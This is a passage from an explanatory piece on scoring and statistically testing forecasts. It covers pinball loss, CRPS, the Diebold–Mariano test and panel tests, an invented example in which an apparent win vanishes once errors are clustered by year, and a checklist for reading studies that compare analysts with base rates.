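For a single quantile, the proper score is the quantile loss, also called the pinball loss. The 90% quantile is the figure that the outcome has a 90% chance of not exceeding. If τ is the level, q the forecast quantile and y the outcome,

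loss = τ × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q

If a forecaster's 90% quantile for sales growth is 20% and growth turns out to be 30%, the quantile loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. If growth is 10%, the loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1 point. In general, slightly raising q, the forecast of the τ quantile, reduces the loss by τ per point when the outcome is above q and increases it by 1 − τ per point when the outcome is below. These effects balance on average when the chance of an outcome below q is exactly τ, so forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the quantile they believe. At τ = 0.5 the loss is half the absolute error, so absolute error rewards forecasting the median.

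The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole distribution. It equals twice the average of the quantile losses over every level from 0 to 1, and its usual definition is

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be x or less, and the term in square brackets is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. The score adds up the squared gaps over all values of x, and lower is better. Unlike the PIT, it rewards narrow distributions as well as well-calibrated ones. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give an equivalent form that is easier to calculate:

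CRPS = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution. A point forecast puts all its probability on one value, so the last term is zero and the score becomes the absolute error. The same score can therefore be used for an analyst's single number and for the distribution of results in a reference class.

In an invented example, five similar firms grew by −4%, 2%, 5%, 8% and 19%, and the company being forecast then grew by 12%. The five results differ from 12% by 8.8 percentage points on average. Two random draws from the class, which can both be the same firm, differ by 8.32 points on average. Half of that is subtracted, so the class scores 8.8 − 4.16 = 4.64. An analyst who forecast 6% scores 6 and loses to the class, since the lower score wins, even though 6% is closer to the result than the class median of 5%.

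The analyst lost because the score rewards stating uncertainty, and nobody had asked the analyst to do so. A fairer test builds a distribution around the forecast from the errors of earlier forecasts. If results have differed from this analyst's forecasts by −8, −3, 0, 3 and 8 points, the forecast of 6% becomes −2%, 3%, 6%, 9% and 14%. That distribution scores 6.8 − 3.04 = 3.76, so the analyst wins. The range of analysts' current forecasts would be a poor substitute for past errors, because *You have a point* finds that analysts' and managers' forecasts greatly understate how much earnings vary.

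A fair test of forecast ranges should measure how wide they are and how far results fall outside them, as well as how often results fall inside. Gneiting and Raftery's interval score penalizes both width and misses. For a 95% range, each unit by which the outcome falls outside counts as heavily against the forecast as 40 units of width. They simulated three methods of making 95% ranges, all of which contained the outcome about 95% of the time. The narrowest, 3.79 units wide on average, scored worse than one 4.00 wide because it shrank to a single point when the outcome was hardest to predict.

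Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank the same two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. So the tester should choose the score that matches the errors the user cares about, such as missing a collapse in sales.

### Count the independent cases

To judge whether a win could be luck, the tester subtracts the model's loss from the expert's in every case and studies the differences. This removes much of what affects both sides, such as a recession that makes every forecast worse.

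The standard tool is the Diebold–Mariano test, which Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It divides the average difference by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / √(V / T)

Here d̄ is the average difference and T the number of periods. V is the variance of the differences plus twice the covariances between differences one period apart, two periods apart and so on, up to one less than the horizon. If neither side is more accurate, DM should fall between about −2 and 2 in 95% of tests. The test works with any measure of loss and doesn't require knowing how anyone made a forecast, so it suits analysts' forecasts.

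The covariances account for the overlap between long forecasts, since one recession can spoil two five-year forecasts made a year apart. With few periods, the estimated covariances can be far off. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) show in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* that the estimate of V is often negative for forecasts several periods ahead. A variance can't be negative, so the test then has no standard error.

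The test also becomes less able to detect a real advantage when the differences in forecast accuracy are strongly correlated over time. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) shows that it can then fail to detect that a naive benchmark is less accurate than a proper forecast. A finding of no significant difference may therefore mean only that the data are insufficient to show which forecast is more accurate.

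A shock such as a financial crisis affects many companies at once, which also complicates a test that pools their forecasts. Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, split each difference in accuracy between two forecasts into the company's average difference, the effect of shocks common to all companies, and noise specific to that company. Averaging over more companies reduces the noise but not the effect of the common shocks.

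A test with 1,000 companies over 10 years has 10,000 rows of data. If the company noise has a standard deviation of 10 and the yearly shock shared by all companies has a standard deviation of 1, the shock accounts for only 1% of the variance of a single difference. But the variance of the overall average is 1/10 + 100/10,000 = 0.11, so its standard error is 0.33, compared with 0.10 if the rows were treated as independent. The 10,000 rows contain about as much information as 920 independent cases, and adding another 9,000 companies would reduce the standard error only to 0.32.

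### A win that disappears

In this invented example, a researcher compares analysts' forecasts with reference-class forecasts for 100 companies in each of five years. The table shows the analysts' average squared error each year minus that of the reference class, so a positive number means the reference class was more accurate.

| Year | Average difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | +12 |
| 2 | −4 |
| 3 | +1 |
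| 4 | −3 |
| 5 | +9 |
| All years | +3 |

Within each year, the differences between companies have a standard deviation of 20. If the researcher treats all 500 rows as independent, the standard error of the average is 0.94 and the result is 3.2 standard errors from zero. That would happen by chance about once in 700 tests, so the reference class seems clearly more accurate.

When the cases are grouped by year, the five yearly averages have a standard deviation of 7.2, so the standard error of their mean is 7.2/√5 = 3.2. The average difference of 3 is therefore only 0.9 standard errors from zero. With five years, it would have to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero to be significant at the usual 5% level. Luck alone would produce a difference this large about 40% of the time. Leaving out year 1, perhaps a year with an unexpected recession, cuts the average difference to 0.75.

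The reference class may still be better, but five years of data are too few to show it. If its true advantage is 3 and the yearly averages vary this much, the researcher would need about 25 years of data for a result of that size to be significant.

An average can also hide differences between groups. Analysts might be more accurate than the base rate on large companies and less accurate by the same amount on small ones, so the average difference would be zero. Akgun and colleagues therefore test separately whether accuracy is equal overall and whether it is equal within each group. In their data, OECD and IMF growth forecasts for 29 countries were about equally accurate. The IMF's inflation forecasts for 127 countries differed significantly in accuracy from a random walk, especially before the financial crisis. Common shocks were strong in both comparisons.

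### What no design fully removes

Some experts already use base rates, so the test compares a base rate with a forecast that partly contains it. A tester can ask instead whether the base rate would improve the expert's forecast, by estimating w in

outcome = expert's forecast + w × (base rate − expert's forecast) + error

If w is clearly above zero, the base rate contains useful information that the expert missed. If w is close to zero, the base rate may be useless or the expert may already have used it fully, and published forecasts can't show which. An experiment that shows the base rate to a random half of the experts could help distinguish the two explanations, but this requires a new survey and can't be done with old forecasts.

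Managers' influence over both forecasts and results also helps the analysts. Bradshaw et al. point out that experts who forecast interest rates or economic growth, which no company controls, lack this advantage. The model lacks it too. Testing sales forecasts, or forecasts made a year or more ahead, reduces the advantage but doesn't remove it, since a company can still ship goods early to reach a sales target.

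Analysts' employers and clients reward things other than accuracy. Hilary and Hsu (2013), in *Analyst Forecast Consistency*, found that analysts with consistent errors moved share prices more, and that consistency mattered more than stated accuracy. Consistent analysts were also less likely to lose status and more likely to be named to the profession's All-Star list. Some deliberately forecast too low to make their errors more regular. A reader can correct for a steady error, as with guidance that is always low by the same amount, but a test of raw errors counts it as a fault.

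The tester can score the analysts' forecasts twice, once as published and once after subtracting each analyst's average error from earlier years. The second score gives analysts the same chance to learn from the past as the model has. The correction works only while the bias stays the same, and the typical error in analysts' last forecasts changed direction in the 1990s. Neither score shows what analysts privately believed, because the data contain only published forecasts.

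### A checklist for reading a published comparison

1. Which figure counts as the result, and did the researchers fit the model to that same figure? Be wary if analysts' forecasts of operating earnings meet reported net income.
2. On what date did each side make its forecast? A consensus without a date could contain forecasts that are months old.
3. Could anyone have had the model's data, variables and training text on that date? An unusually large win for the model is a reason to look harder.
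4. How many reference classes or models did the researchers try, and did they report them all?
5. How many companies were there at the start and at the end? If many are missing, look for a rule about failures and takeovers.
6. Did both sides forecast the same companies in the same years?
7. Does the winner stay the same under both squared and absolute error?
8. Does the win survive without the smallest companies, the cheapest shares or the worst single year?
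9. How many separate years do the data cover, and did the researchers group the cases by year when they calculated the standard error? For five-year forecasts, divide the number of years by five to get a rough count of independent periods.
10. How large is the win in cents or percentage points, and is it big enough to change a decision?
11. Did the researchers also test a combination of the expert and the base rate? If it beats both, the question of which one won matters much less.
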